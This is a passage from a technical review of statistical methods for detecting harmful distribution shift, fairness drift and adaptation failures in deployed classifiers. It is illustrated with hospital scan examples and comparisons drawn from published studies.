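The price is wider intervals. Shekhar and Ramdas (2023), in *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences*, give an example for bell-curve data with a standard deviation of 1, where the interval is the average so far plus or minus

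1.7 × √[(log log(2t) + 0.72 × log(10.4/α)) / t].

At 50 observations this is twice as wide as an ordinary 95% interval, and at a million it is 2.2 times as wide. Matching the precision of an ordinary interval therefore takes four to five times as much data.

Many confidence sequences come from an argument about betting. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, use it to test directly whether a risk has passed a fixed limit. For B's limit of 15%, let z be 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer. B starts with an imaginary wealth of 1, and each label multiplies it by

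1 + λ × (z − 0.15),

where λ is the size of the bet. B can change λ at any time, but only on the basis of earlier labels. If the error is at most 15%, no way of betting makes the wealth grow on average. A result called Ville's inequality then says that the chance of the wealth ever reaching 1/α is at most α. B can therefore raise the alarm when its wealth reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm over the whole life of the classifier.

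The best fixed bet for detecting an error rate of 20% is λ = 0.39, which multiplies the wealth by 1.33 for each mistake and by 0.94 for each correct answer. Four mistakes in the first 20 labels would bring the wealth to only 1.2. Seven mistakes, enough for an alarm in the one-off test, would bring it to 3.4. This test is slower to raise an alarm, but B can keep labelling until the evidence is strong enough, which the one-off test doesn't allow. To get a confidence sequence, B would run the same betting test against every possible error rate and keep the rates against which its wealth has stayed below 1/α.

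The table compares this test with weekly and quarterly tests that use a Bonferroni correction for one year. It gives the average wait for an alarm if the error has been too high from the start and B labels 20 scans a week.

| True error | Weekly tests, 20 labels each | Quarterly tests, 260 labels each | Betting on every label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 390 weeks | 28 weeks | 17 weeks |
| 30% | 21 weeks | 13 weeks | 4 weeks |
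| 40% | 4 weeks | 13 weeks | 2 weeks |

Small batches quickly reveal when a classifier has become very bad, but almost never when its error has risen to 20%. Large batches can detect the smaller rise, but even a disastrous classifier stays in use until the batch is full. Betting avoids having to choose between small and large batches because it carries evidence over from one week to the next. The first row slightly overstates how well betting does, because the bet there happens to suit the true error. In practice B would have to learn a good bet from its labels, as Timans and colleagues do.

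### Monitoring the risk with labels

The betting test above treats the limit of 15% as known, but A's error rate is itself an estimate. Podkopaev and Ramdas allow for this. Their null hypothesis is the one given earlier, that the target risk is at most the source risk plus the tolerance. They compute an upper confidence bound on the source risk once, from a labelled reference sample of fixed size. For the target risk they use the lower end of a confidence sequence and update it as labels arrive. The monitor raises the alarm as soon as

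lower bound on target risk > upper bound on source risk + tolerance.

This limits false alarms because a false alarm can occur only if at least one bound is wrong. When the null hypothesis is true and both bounds are correct, the lower bound is at most the target risk, which is at most the source risk plus the tolerance, which is at most the upper bound plus the tolerance, so no alarm can occur. If each bound has a 2.5% chance of ever being wrong, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, however long the monitoring lasts.

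The proof holds for any kind of shift, including a concept shift that leaves the scans unchanged. It requires a loss with a known maximum, independent observations, and true labels for at least some target inputs. The labels can arrive late or in batches, but they must come from a representative set of scans.

With 2,000 reference scans, the upper bound on A's 10% error is about 11.3%, so B's lower bound has to pass 16.3% instead of 15%. If B's error is 20%, this takes roughly 2,000 labels with a general-purpose confidence sequence, or about 800 with bets suited to that error rate. At 20 labels a week, B would need about 100 weeks for the first and 40 for the second. Hospital A can reduce the number of labels B needs by measuring its own error on more scans.

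Podkopaev and Ramdas first tried the monitor on a simulated label shift much like B's. The rarer class made up 25% of the source, and the classifier missed 33% of it and wrongly flagged 6% of the other class. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, the shift becomes harmful once the rarer class passes 44%. They used 1,000 source examples and up to 2,000 labelled target examples, in batches of 50. With that many source examples, the upper bound was about 2.5 percentage points above the measured risk. Bounds that adapt to the variance of the losses detected harmful shifts more often than bounds that ignore it, and betting-based bounds did best. Larger rises in error took fewer labels to detect.

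They then tested the monitor on altered images. They trained a network on clean handwritten digits and gave it digits that were blurred, shifted, or overlaid with a zigzag. With a tolerance of 10 points, only shifting the digits consistently set off the alarm, although it looks like the mildest change to a human eye. Five separately trained networks gave the same result. They also added three levels of fog to photographs and monitored how often a prediction set left out the true label. With a tolerance of 5 points, only the thickest fog consistently set off the alarm. Several visible changes did not consistently raise an alarm because they did little harm, and the monitor's null hypothesis allows for such changes.

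Researchers have since applied similar tools to calibration, fairness and forecasts, according to the review in *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026). *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) extends the monitor to models that adapt while in use.

### Alarms for any change

Conformal test martingales use the same betting argument, but their null hypothesis is that the observations are exchangeable. The user scores how well each new observation fits the model, then ranks that score among the earlier ones. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely. The user bets that new observations will fit unusually badly and raises the alarm when the wealth reaches 1/α.

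An alarm shows that the data stream has changed, but not that the risk has passed a limit. Podkopaev and Ramdas illustrated this with their simulated label shift, using scores based on true labels. In an almost entirely benign scenario, the rarer class rose slowly from 10% to 45%, and in one that was harmful throughout, it rose slowly from 50% to 85%. The martingales behaved much the same in both, and reliably detected only a sharp rise from 10% to 90%.

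The martingales also missed a harmful shift that was present from the start. If the rarer class makes up 75% of the target from the first observation, every observation comes from the same distribution and there is no change to find, even though the classifier's error is 13 points higher than on the source. Starting with 100 observations from the source helped, but most of the 50 runs still raised no alarm. Hospital B is in this position on its first day. Even when a martingale's wealth does grow, it can shrink again as the new distribution becomes normal. These results come from one simple betting scheme. A better one might detect more, but it would still test for change rather than harm. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), a paper on monitoring automated risk decisions, gives this as a reason to prefer methods that target harm.

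Dependence between observations is a more serious problem because it can invalidate the guarantee. In *The Premise Is the Problem*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) studied models that forecast the next 96 values of a series. The outcomes of two consecutive forecasts share 95 of their 96 values, so the scores are far from exchangeable. In simulations where nothing had changed, this overlap alone increased the runs with a false alarm from 2 or 3 in 60 to 58 or 59 in 60. Using only every 96th forecast restored the guarantee. At a hospital, repeated scans of one patient could have a similar effect.

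### Monitoring with few labels or none

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, replace the true errors in Podkopaev and Ramdas's monitor with predicted ones. They train a second model on labelled source data to predict how large the classifier's error will be on each input, and they mark every input whose predicted error is above a cut-off. They choose the cut-off on the source data to catch as many truly high errors as possible while keeping false marks to at most 20% of all marks. In use, the monitor tracks the share of inputs it marks.

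The limit on false alarms survives if false marks are no more common in the target than in the source:

P_target(marked, but error low) ≤ P_source(marked, but error low),

where the left side is an average over all the data so far. Suppose the second model marks 5% of A's scans, and 1% of all A's scans are false marks. If it marks 20% of the scans at another hospital, the condition implies that at least 19% of that hospital's scans are errors, which is above the limit of 15%. But if the new hospital's scanner gives images an unfamiliar texture that makes the second model mark scans the classifier reads correctly, the 19% is wrong and the alarm may be false. Without labels, the hospital can't tell these cases apart.

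Amoukou and colleagues checked the condition on their own data. It held in about half the cases, and in the others the excess was often below 1 percentage point. However, most of their experiments use a more powerful version of the test, which compares only the errors that the second model catches. Its guarantee covers a rise in those errors, so it could raise an alarm when errors have become easier to predict but not more common.

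With right-or-wrong scoring, a classifier that always gives the more probable class is right at least half of the time on every type of scan. At least half of any second model's marks would then be false, far above the 20% allowed. The method therefore needs a graded loss or a classifier with weak spots that another model can find. In their main experiments, Amoukou and colleagues created such weak spots by leaving certain groups out of the training data and bringing them back later.

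In those experiments, the monitor detected 83% of harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. Averaging the predicted errors detected 67% of harmful shifts, and 41% of its alarms were false. On American census data, with real differences between states and years, the monitor detected 48% of harmful shifts, and 2% of its alarms were false. On average, an alarm came about 430 inputs after the shift.

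Amoukou and colleagues also compared their monitor with the Detectron on health survey data. With 2,000 inputs or more, the Detectron detected at least 96% of harmful shifts, but about 60% of its alarms were false. Their monitor detected between 40% and 74% of harmful shifts, and at most 4% of its alarms were false. However, with samples of 100, the Detectron raised the alarm in 1,126 of 1,700 cases (66%) before any shift had begun. A correctly calibrated Detectron should do so in about 5% of cases. The Detectron was probably miscalibrated, so we can learn little about the two methods from this comparison.

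*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* combines a few true labels with a second model's predictions, and its limit on false alarms holds however bad those predictions are. At each step in its experiments, one input arrives with a true label and 15 arrive without. The second model labels all 16, and prediction-powered inference combines its labels with the true one to estimate the risk. The monitor feeds these estimates into a confidence sequence and applies Podkopaev and Ramdas's alarm rule. The weight on the predictions can change over time, but it must depend only on earlier data. Otherwise the estimates could become biased, and the limit on false alarms might not hold.

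The gain in speed was modest. The table shows when the true risk passed the limit and when the monitors raised the alarm, measured in steps of one true label each.

| Task | Risk passes the limit | Alarm with predictions | Alarm with labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs with growing noise | 600 | 760 | 800 |
| The same, with a squared loss and the classifier's own predictions | not given | 760 | 790 |
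| Questions to a language model | 280 | 500 | 530 |

In the first task, the predictions shortened the delay from 200 labels to 160. At B's rate of 20 labels a week, that would cut the delay from ten weeks to eight. The label-free monitor from *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* raised no alarm during that experiment. The experiments allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, and the delays would be longer with a stricter limit.

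A better second model shortens the delay before an alarm. In the language model task, the average alarm came at step 509 with the weakest of five second models and at step 450 with the strongest. Poor predictions can even make detection slower, because the corrected estimate can fall below 0 or rise above 1, while an ordinary error lies between 0 and 1, and a confidence sequence has to allow for the wider range. The predictions speed up detection only if they reduce the variance enough to offset the effect of that wider range.

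### When the change comes late

When the target distribution can drift, Podkopaev and Ramdas monitor the running risk, which is the average risk since monitoring began. A long period of low error can therefore hide a recent drop in accuracy. Suppose the classifier's error at B is 10% for a year and then jumps to 20%. The running risk takes another full year to reach 15%, so a monitor with a 15% threshold would not raise an alarm before then, even if it measured the running risk exactly. If the error jumps to 30% instead, the delay is 17 weeks. Prediction-powered risk monitoring also uses the running risk, so it has the same problem.

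Timans and colleagues instead test the null hypothesis that the risk is within the limit at every step, so even a short period above the limit violates it. This makes late changes detectable in principle, but a naive bettor would still detect them slowly. With the fixed bet from the earlier example, a year at 10% error shrinks B's wealth to about two trillionths. If the error then rose to 20%, B would need almost three years of labels just to get back to 1. Their worst-case estimate of the detection delay therefore grows with the time before the change.

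Their bettor reduces these losses by staking nothing while the average error so far is below the limit, but it then starts betting late because that average must first rise. A sliding window, which uses only the most recent observations, reacts faster but makes false alarms more likely, since a short run of bad luck affects the average more in a small window. Timans and colleagues found that averaging observations in batches of as few as ten reduces noise and tends to shorten the delay. However, they count the delay in steps, and each step then uses ten labels. For a hospital with a fixed number of labels a week, larger batches also mean fewer steps each week.

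Another solution is to start a new test at every step and raise an alarm as soon as any of the tests does. Podkopaev and Ramdas note that the chance of ever raising a false alarm is then no longer small, but the average time until one is at least 1/α steps. Shekhar and Ramdas argue that detecting changes quickly requires accepting an occasional false alarm.

Their own method also estimates when the change happened. At each step it computes two confidence sequences, one running forward from the first observation and the other running backward from the latest. If the risk has never changed, both should contain the same true value. After a change, the forward sequence settles near the old risk and the backward one near the new risk. The method raises an alarm when an interval from one sequence no longer overlaps an interval from the other, and it places the change at the moment where the two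 are farthest apart. To look only for harm, the user compares upper bounds from the forward sequence with lower bounds from the backward one.

If nothing changes, the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/(2α) − 3/2 observations. At α = 5%, this lower bound is only 8.5 observations, so the user needs a much smaller α. To average at least five years between false alarms at 20 labels a week, B needs an α of about 0.0001.

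Shekhar and Ramdas prove an upper limit on the average delay of the two-way method. Once there are enough observations from before the change to estimate the old risk, adding more of them no longer raises this limit. With a forward sequence alone, the delay grows roughly with the square root of the number of observations before the change. Small changes are hard to find with either method, and halving the size of the change roughly quadruples the delay of the two-way method. In one simulated run, the mean of normally distributed data rose by 0.4 standard deviations after observation 800, and the alarm came at observation 1,264.

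Shekhar and Ramdas don't prove any guarantee for their estimate of when the change happened, but it was accurate in most of their simulations. For a hospital, the estimate may be as useful as the alarm. If it falls in the week when B replaced a scanner, the staff know where to look first and which of the scans since then to reread.

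## Testing whether the shift makes the classifier unfair

The overall error rate can stay within the tolerance while the classifier becomes much worse for one group of patients. Suppose a minority makes up 10% of a hospital's patients, and the classifier used to misclassify 10% of scans in every group. If its error rises to 30% for the minority and falls to 7.8% for everyone else, the overall error is still 10%. If everyone else's error stays at 10%, the minority's error can reach 60% before the overall error passes the limit of 15%. A hospital that wants to catch such differences has to test for them separately.

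### Three measures of fairness

| Measure | What must be equal across groups | What it takes to check |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | The share of all patients flagged | Predictions and group membership |
| Equal opportunity | The share of diseased patients flagged (the true positive rate) | The same, plus true labels |
| Equalised odds | The true positive rate, and the share of healthy patients flagged (the false positive rate) | The same, plus true labels |

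Two groups rarely match exactly on a fairness measure, so the user measures the gap between them and compares it with a tolerance. The user can test demographic parity without labels. It compares the two groups' flag rates, so the chi-squared and permutation tests apply directly. Testing the other two measures requires either target labels or an assumption about the shift.

Equal flag rates are weak evidence that a classifier finds disease equally well in both groups. Suppose younger patients resemble those at hospital A, and older patients resemble those at the hospital with the blurred scans. The classifier then flags 18% of each group, so demographic parity holds, but it misses 30% of diseased patients in the younger group and 60% in the older group.

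Which measure to use depends on which mistakes do the most harm. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, recommend comparing missed cases for models that warn of sepsis, because a patient can die if the alert comes late. By the same reasoning, equal opportunity suits a classifier that detects disease in scans.

### How each kind of shift changes the gaps

If only the group sizes change, all three gaps stay the same, because each rate is calculated within a group. Changes within a group are harder to interpret. Suppose disease is equally common among younger and older patients at hospital A, and the classifier flags 18% of each group. At a new hospital, it still flags 18% of younger patients but 44% of older ones. The table gives two explanations, both again assuming that the flag is the only recorded feature of a scan.

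| | Younger patients | Older patients under label shift | Older patients under covariate shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18% | 44% | 44% |
| Diseased | 20% | 60% | 38% |
| Diseased patients flagged | 70% | 70% | 89% |
| Healthy patients flagged | 5% | 5% | 16% |

Label shift within a group does not change how diseased and healthy scans look, so both error rates stay the same and equalised odds still holds. Demographic parity fails by 26 points, but only because older patients are more often ill. Covariate shift preserves the chance of disease given the flag, and here it creates a gap between groups in both error rates and the flag rate. Since the predictions are identical in both cases, unlabelled scans cannot show whether equalised odds still holds, however many there are.

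*Fairness Violations and Mitigation under Covariate Shift* (Singh et al., 2021) gives general conditions for fairness to carry over from source to target. It uses a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, in which a variable for the environment points to whatever differs between the two. Demographic parity carries over if the features the model uses have the same distribution within each group in the target as in the source. Equalised odds carries over if those features have the same distribution within each combination of group and true label. Only the condition for demographic parity can be tested without target labels.

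Using a classifier can also change the labels. In *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed*, Mishler and Dalmasso (2022) simulate a model that predicts which loan applicants will become homeowners. Loan officers respond by approving more applicants from one group who received negative predictions, and the loans help those people buy homes. The model's negative predictions for that group become less accurate, although the applicants and the predictions are the same as before. Mishler and Dalmasso prove that this kind of concept shift leaves demographic parity unchanged but generally changes each group's error rates, so a monitor that tracks only flag rates would miss it.

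Real shifts can combine several of these changes. In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) trained a skin-condition classifier on 12,024 cases from two American states, then tested it on 1,843 labelled cases from Colombia. The largest accuracy gap between age groups was 1.05 points on the American cases and 12.86 points on the Colombian ones.

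To find out why, they tested each part of the data in turn, after reweighting the cases so that the causes of that part had the same distribution in both places. The Colombian patients were older. After adjustment for age and sex, three of the 27 categories of skin condition still differed in frequency, and after adjustment for the condition as well, the images still differed. None of the conditions that would allow fairness to carry over was met. Only the age comparison can be made without diagnoses. On random splits of the same data, the tests' false alarm rate was close to the intended 5%, though it varied more with small samples.

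Schrouff and colleagues also took a model that predicts long stays and moved it from general intensive care units to cardiac ones. The largest accuracy gap between age groups was about 7 points in both types of unit. However, the model was less accurate for patients aged 45 to 64 than for others in the general units, and more accurate for them in the cardiac ones. An audit that recorded only the size of the gap would have found no change. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) keeps the sign of each gap for this reason.

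### One diseased patient

A group that makes up 10% of hospital B's patients supplies about five of its 50 scans. If 20% of the group has the disease, as at A, about one of those five patients is diseased, and there is a 36% chance that the sample contains none. Suppose radiologists label all 50 scans and find one diseased patient from the group. The exact 95% confidence interval for the group's miss rate is 0% to 97.5% if the classifier catches that case, and 2.5% to 100% if it misses it. At B's true prevalence of 60%, the sample would contain about three diseased patients from the group, which is still far too few to test for a gap in miss rates between groups.

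Demographic parity is easier to test because all five patients count, but the test is still weak. If B knows that the flag rate for everyone else is 18%, a one-sided test at the 5% level rejects parity only when at least three of the five are flagged. If the group's true flag rate were 44%, the test would detect the difference only 39% of the time.

Roy and colleagues point out that the effective sample size for a gap in true positive rates is generally the number of positive cases in the smaller group. They simulated 16 diseases and compared patients by 15 attributes, such as sex, income and insurance. The rank correlation between the size of an attribute's gap and how often that gap was significant was 0.56. It rose to 0.78 when they divided each gap by the smallest gap detectable with that attribute's data. Which gaps are found to be significant therefore depends partly on which groups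 have the most data.

Even a large data set can contain too few cases to compare a classifier's error rates between groups. *Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) studied models that predict complications after surgery at hospitals for American veterans. The first test set held about 34,000 operations, but only about 2,600 were on women, and at the average death rate fewer than 30 of these women would have died within 30 days. The true positive rate for deaths was 9 percentage points higher for women than for men, with a 95% confidence interval from 22.5 points lower to 21.5 points higher.

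### Getting more evidence about a small group

Suppose the minority makes up 10% of patients, disease affects 20% of each group, and the classifier misses 30% of diseased patients in the majority and 50% in the minority. Detecting this gap with 80% power takes roughly 2,500 randomly chosen labels, which would include about 50 diseased patients from the minority. If the hospital labels equal numbers from each group, it needs only about 930. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* likewise holds that reliable estimates for many groups require information spread evenly across them. But the hospital still has to collect about 4,650 scans to find 465 from the minority. To estimate the overall error from this sample, it also has to weight the groups by their true shares.

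Pooling labels over time is slow. With 20 random labels a week, the sample includes one diseased minority patient every two or three weeks, so collecting 50 takes more than two years. Pooling also hides recent changes, as the running risk does.

A hospital that can't estimate a gap may still be able to bound it, using an outside fact such as the registry figure in the earlier example. If 80% of older patients have the disease and the classifier flags 44% of all older patients, it finds at most 44 of every 80 with the disease, or 55%. If labels show that it finds 70% of the diseased younger patients, equal opportunity fails by at least 15 percentage points, whatever kind of shift has occurred. But if 60% of older patients had the disease, the same flag rate would mean the classifier could be finding anywhere from 7% to 73% of those patients, a range too wide to show whether equal opportunity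 fails.

### Testing many groups

The number of comparisons grows quickly with the number of groups. *From Fragile to Certified* (2025) defines demographic parity as keeping the gap between every pair of groups within a set limit. Five ethnic groups form 10 pairs, and splitting each group by sex raises that to 45. The Bonferroni correction would then require a p-value of about 0.001 for each pair, which is almost never possible with a small group.

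Roy and colleagues use the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among all alarms, instead of the chance of any false alarm. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank k for which

p-value of rank k ≤ k × α / m,

and rejects the k null hypotheses with the smallest p-values. Suppose five comparisons give p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.02, 0.3 and 0.6. At α = 5%, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the procedure reports three gaps. Bonferroni would report only the smallest p-value. The standard guarantee for the procedure assumes that the tests are independent or positively dependent, and comparisons that share a group may not meet this condition.

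Reporting only the worst-off group doesn't avoid the problem, because which group comes last depends partly on chance. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, compared groups defined by race and sex in American census data. Rerunning the same audit with a different random seed changed which group had the lowest accuracy in 58% of the comparisons, even though Tomar had excluded groups with fewer than 25 people in the test data. That rule would exclude B's five patients.

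### Fairness after deployment

*Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* uses the term fairness drift for performance that changes differently across groups. Davis and colleagues looked for it in 1.74 million operations. They trained models to predict death, readmission and pneumonia on data from 2013, then checked the models every quarter until 2023. They compared men with women and Black patients with White patients, but left out smaller racial groups for lack of data.

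Fairness drifted both in the original models and in versions recalibrated whenever overall performance declined. When fairness was drifting, recalibration restored it in some cases and worsened it in others. A hospital that monitors only overall performance could therefore make the classifier less fair by recalibrating it.

Several recent papers propose monitoring fairness directly. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) recommends a set of hypothesis tests, including one for whether errors concentrate in particular subgroups. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) notes that its test for a loss of performance between source and target can also compare two groups, by treating one as the source and the other as the target.

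*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) monitors the demographic parity gap with CUSUM (cumulative sum). The monitor adds up the amounts by which successive gaps exceed 11 points and raises an alarm when the total passes 10. A steady gap of 15 points adds 4 each time, so the alarm comes at the third observation. The paper tests this only on simulated drift.

This monitor needs no labels, but it would fail with samples like B's. If both groups have a true flag rate of 18%, the measured gap between a group of five patients and a group of 45 averages about 14 points, because chance differences in either direction count as a gap. With one such sample a week, the monitor would typically raise a false alarm within a few weeks.

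Roy and colleagues found another weakness when they applied CUSUM to the equalised odds gap in their simulated data. At their standard threshold, CUSUM raised 27 false alarms and missed eight shifts. These failures depended much more on which simulated set of patients it was monitoring than on the disease, so a threshold tuned on one set did not work on another. The betting test avoids this tuning. A hospital could run it on the minority's diseased patients alone and its limit on false alarms would hold, but the test would still get only one new patient every two or three weeks.

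### When group membership is missing

Many hospitals don't record race, and some patients decline to give it. A hospital might then use other information, such as a patient's neighbourhood, to guess who belongs to the minority. Suppose the true miss rates are 50% in the minority and 30% in the majority, and the guess is right for 80% of the minority and 95% of the majority. More than a third of the diseased patients the hospital assigns to the minority then belong to the majority. The measured gap is 12 points instead of the true 20, assuming that errors in the guesses are unrelated to the classifier's errors. If they are related, the measured gap could be too large or too small.

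Tomar studied how missing group labels affect which method an audit recommends for making a model fairer. Tomar hid between 20% and 100% of the labels from the methods. This changed the recommendation in 37.3% of comparisons, while rerunning the audit with complete labels changed it in 53.8%. These results don't show that missing labels are harmless, because Tomar still used everyone's true group to evaluate the methods, which a hospital with missing records can't do. The reruns also drew different people from the data, which accounts for part of their higher figure.

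### Methods that adapt without testing

Much of the research on fairness under shift adapts the classifier without first testing whether it needs adapting. The survey *Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts* (2024) lists 26 works, of which 11 address only covariate shift and just one addresses only label shift.

Singh and colleagues choose which features to use by checking their causal graph for the conditions described above, then train a model with a limit on unfairness. In a simulated flu diagnosis task, clinics differed in how well they measured temperature. Dropping temperature from the model kept its accuracy stable but made it less fair until they added the limit on unfairness.

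They then predicted kidney injury in about 24,000 intensive care patients. They created a shift by removing half the women from the source data and deleting a blood test result from half the target records. The fairness limit reduced the violation of equalised odds by 47%, while the area under the precision-recall curve fell by 0.8%. The method depends on a correct graph, and it returns no model if no set of features meets the conditions.

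In *Robust Fairness under Covariate Shift*, Rezaei, Liu and colleagues (2020) train a classifier to be accurate and fair even when the target inputs have the least favourable labels that still match certain statistics of the source. Across four data sets and three strengths of shift, this classifier had the smallest equal opportunity gap in 10 of 12 settings. The target samples ranged from about 180 to about 2,500 people.

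The method in *Fairness under Covariate Shift* (Havaldar, Chauhan and colleagues, 2023) uses only 50 unlabelled target inputs with known group membership. It trains a network on the source labels, pushes it towards confident answers on target inputs unlike those in the source, and makes its internal summaries of the two groups similar on the target. On census data, averaged over 50 runs, the error was 14.8%, compared with 17.7% for an ordinary network, and the accuracy gap between men and women was 3.0 points instead of 5.8. A simpler adaptation, which only rescales the inputs to match the target, had an error of 63%.

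Both studies assume covariate shift and create it in their experiments. Before adapting the classifier, neither method tests whether the shift is covariate shift or whether it has made the classifier unfair. Havaldar and colleagues leave label shift to future work, but their matching step could do serious harm under it. If the summaries of two groups match perfectly, the classifier flags the same share of both. In the earlier example, 60% of older patients are diseased. If the classifier were adapted to flag only 18% of them, the same share as of younger patients, it would miss at least 70% of diseased older patients, up from 30%.

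### When an alarm costs a group its service

Tests for harmful shift can also affect groups unequally. Ginsberg and colleagues describe a classifier trained on light-skinned faces from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. When they gave the classifier faces that were not light-skinned, the Detectron quickly raised an alarm. Such an alarm is a useful warning that the training data left people out, but it doesn't measure how much worse the classifier performs for them. Rejecting a classifier because of the alarm could also leave the excluded group with worse care, as in the earlier hospital example.

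Suppose the classifier misses 50% of diseased patients in a minority group and 30% in the majority, while doctors working without it miss 60% in both. Withdrawing it for the minority would raise that group's missed cases from 50% to 60% and widen the gap in care. Withdrawing it for everyone would close the gap but make care worse for both groups. Adapting the classifier to close the gap can also make it less accurate. In Tomar's experiments, setting separate cut-offs for each group to equalise their error rates reduced accuracy by 13.3 points, both overall and for the worst-off group.

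Ginsberg and colleagues argue that detecting such shifts does not remove the need to collect more diverse training data. Until a better model exists, the hospital should compare the classifier's miss rate in the affected group with the miss rate of the care that would replace the classifier. Both rates have to come from labelled cases in that group.

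## Deciding whether adaptation would help

A user who has found a harmful shift still has to choose a remedy, and one that helps with one kind of shift can do harm under another. Lowering the classifier's cut-off could reduce Hospital B's error from 20% to 13.5%, while raising the cut-off could increase the error to 38%. Neither a two-sample test nor an estimate of the overall error shows which way to move the cut-off.

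### What each method takes for granted

Importance-weighted retraining trains the classifier again on labelled source data, reweighted to match the target. It assumes covariate shift, under which the best answer for each input does not change, so retraining helps only if the original classifier was too simple, or had too little data, to learn the best answer everywhere. It would not help at B, where a scan with a given score is more likely to show disease than at A, because the reweighted scans from A would still have A's lower probability of disease at that score.

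Prior correction assumes label shift. It leaves the network alone and adjusts its probabilities to the new class frequencies. With two classes,

odds of disease at B = odds at A × [π_B / (1 − π_B)] / [π_A / (1 − π_A)],

where π is the disease prevalence and the odds are the chance of disease divided by the chance of no disease. With 20% prevalence at A and 60% at B, the odds go up sixfold. A scan to which the classifier gives a 1 in 7 chance of disease therefore has an even chance at B, and B should flag every scan above that level. If the scores follow the same bell curves as before and the classifier is calibrated at A, the share of diseased scans missed falls from 30% to 10%. The share of healthy scans wrongly flagged rises from 5% to 18%, and the overall error falls to 13.5%.

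B would have to estimate its prevalence from the flag rate, and with 50 scans the estimate has a standard error of 11 percentage points. That is too rough to prove harm but good enough to improve the classifier, provided that the shift really is a label shift. If the estimate is off by one standard error in either direction, the corrected classifier has an error of about 14%, and if it is off by two, about 16%.

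Recomputed normalisation assumes that the images look different but the class mix is unchanged. Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale the network's internal values to a standard mean and spread using averages saved from training. The adaptation replaces those averages with ones computed from the target inputs. This can remove a change that affects every image, such as a brighter scanner, but it also removes differences caused by a higher rate of disease. *Few-Shot Adaptation of Pre-Trained Networks for Domain Shift* (2022) warns that the method needs large batches with the same class mix as in training. *Channel-Selective Normalization for Label-Shift Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) reports that a changed class mix sometimes causes "catastrophic failure", and that the later layers of a network are more sensitive to it. It proposes recomputing only some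 of the averages, and tests this on fatty liver diagnosis as well as on standard photographs.

Entropy minimisation is usually combined with recomputed normalisation. It adjusts a few of the network's parameters to make its answers on target inputs more confident. The best-known version is Tent. Huzaifa, Schönherr and Eisenhofer (2026) explain in *WISE-ATTA* that the method is meant to help because many shifts lower a model's confidence without changing its answer. At B, however, the classifier misses disease in 18 of every 100 scans, and this training would tend to make it more confident in those wrong answers. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) lists three conditions that such methods rely on: a single type of shift, batches of several inputs, and equally common classes. It also reports that entropy minimisation can collapse when the shift is severe.

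The table shows the results of two remedies, recentring and prior correction, at three hospitals with the same average score. Recentring raises the cut-off by the change in the average score, and prior correction uses the prevalence implied by the flag rate. The first hospital is B. At the second, a new scanner adds a fixed amount to every score, and disease is as common as at A. At the third, scores have the same distribution as at B, but a scan with a given score has the same chance of disease as at A.

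| What has changed | Error if left alone | After prior correction | After recentring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease is more common (label shift) | 20% | 13.5% | 38% |
| A new scanner raises every score | 19% | 32% | 10% |
| The mix of scans (covariate shift) | 15% | 22% | 22% |

Each hospital has a different best action. No test on the scores can tell the first hospital from the third, however many scans it uses. The second flags 36% of its scans instead of 44%, but a sample of 50 scans would often miss that difference. Outside knowledge may be more useful than a better test. Purchase records show whether the scanner is new, and a disease registry might show whether the patients are sicker.

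### Average gains and individual losses

Adaptation often performs very well on standard benchmarks. In *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026) tested it on CIFAR-10-C, a set of photographs with 15 kinds of corruption, each at five strengths. Averaged over the 75 conditions, recomputed normalisation raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points, and Tent raised it by 13.3. On photographs with added noise, the gains were at least 26 points.

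Each method also lowered accuracy in six or seven conditions. Most of these were mild changes, such as slight fog or extra brightness, where the original model was already right at least 90% of the time. The test also favoured adaptation, because the batches held 200 images and came from a test set with equal numbers of each class. A hospital with 50 scans and an unknown disease rate would have a smaller batch and couldn't assume the classes were balanced.

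Results were less encouraging for medical images. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Should This Case Be Adapted?*, took a model that outlines the heart in MRI scans and adapted it to 230 scans from another manufacturer's machines. They measured how well each outline overlapped with the true one. Adaptation made 58.7% of the outlines worse, but a smaller number of larger improvements offset these losses, so the average overlap did not measurably change.

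Wang and colleagues therefore let the model adapt by one step and compare the new outline with the old. If the differences suggest instability, the model goes back to its original outline. This reduced the share of harmed cases to 20%, mostly by undoing the adaptation in 130 of the 230 cases. The average overlap was then 0.849, the same as the original model's, so never adapting would have done as well without harming any cases. On prostate scans, where adaptation helped on average, the same approach lost nearly all of the gain. None of the signals they tried predicted which cases would lose overlap.

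Adaptation usually does not change the final answer. *To Adapt or Not to Adapt?* (2026) examined a method that adjusts the text prompt of a model trained on images and captions. Across 15 benchmarks, the method typically corrected a wrong answer for about 5% of inputs or fewer. Correcting 5% could still improve accuracy substantially, but only if the method made few correct answers wrong.

### How far the data must move before recentring pays

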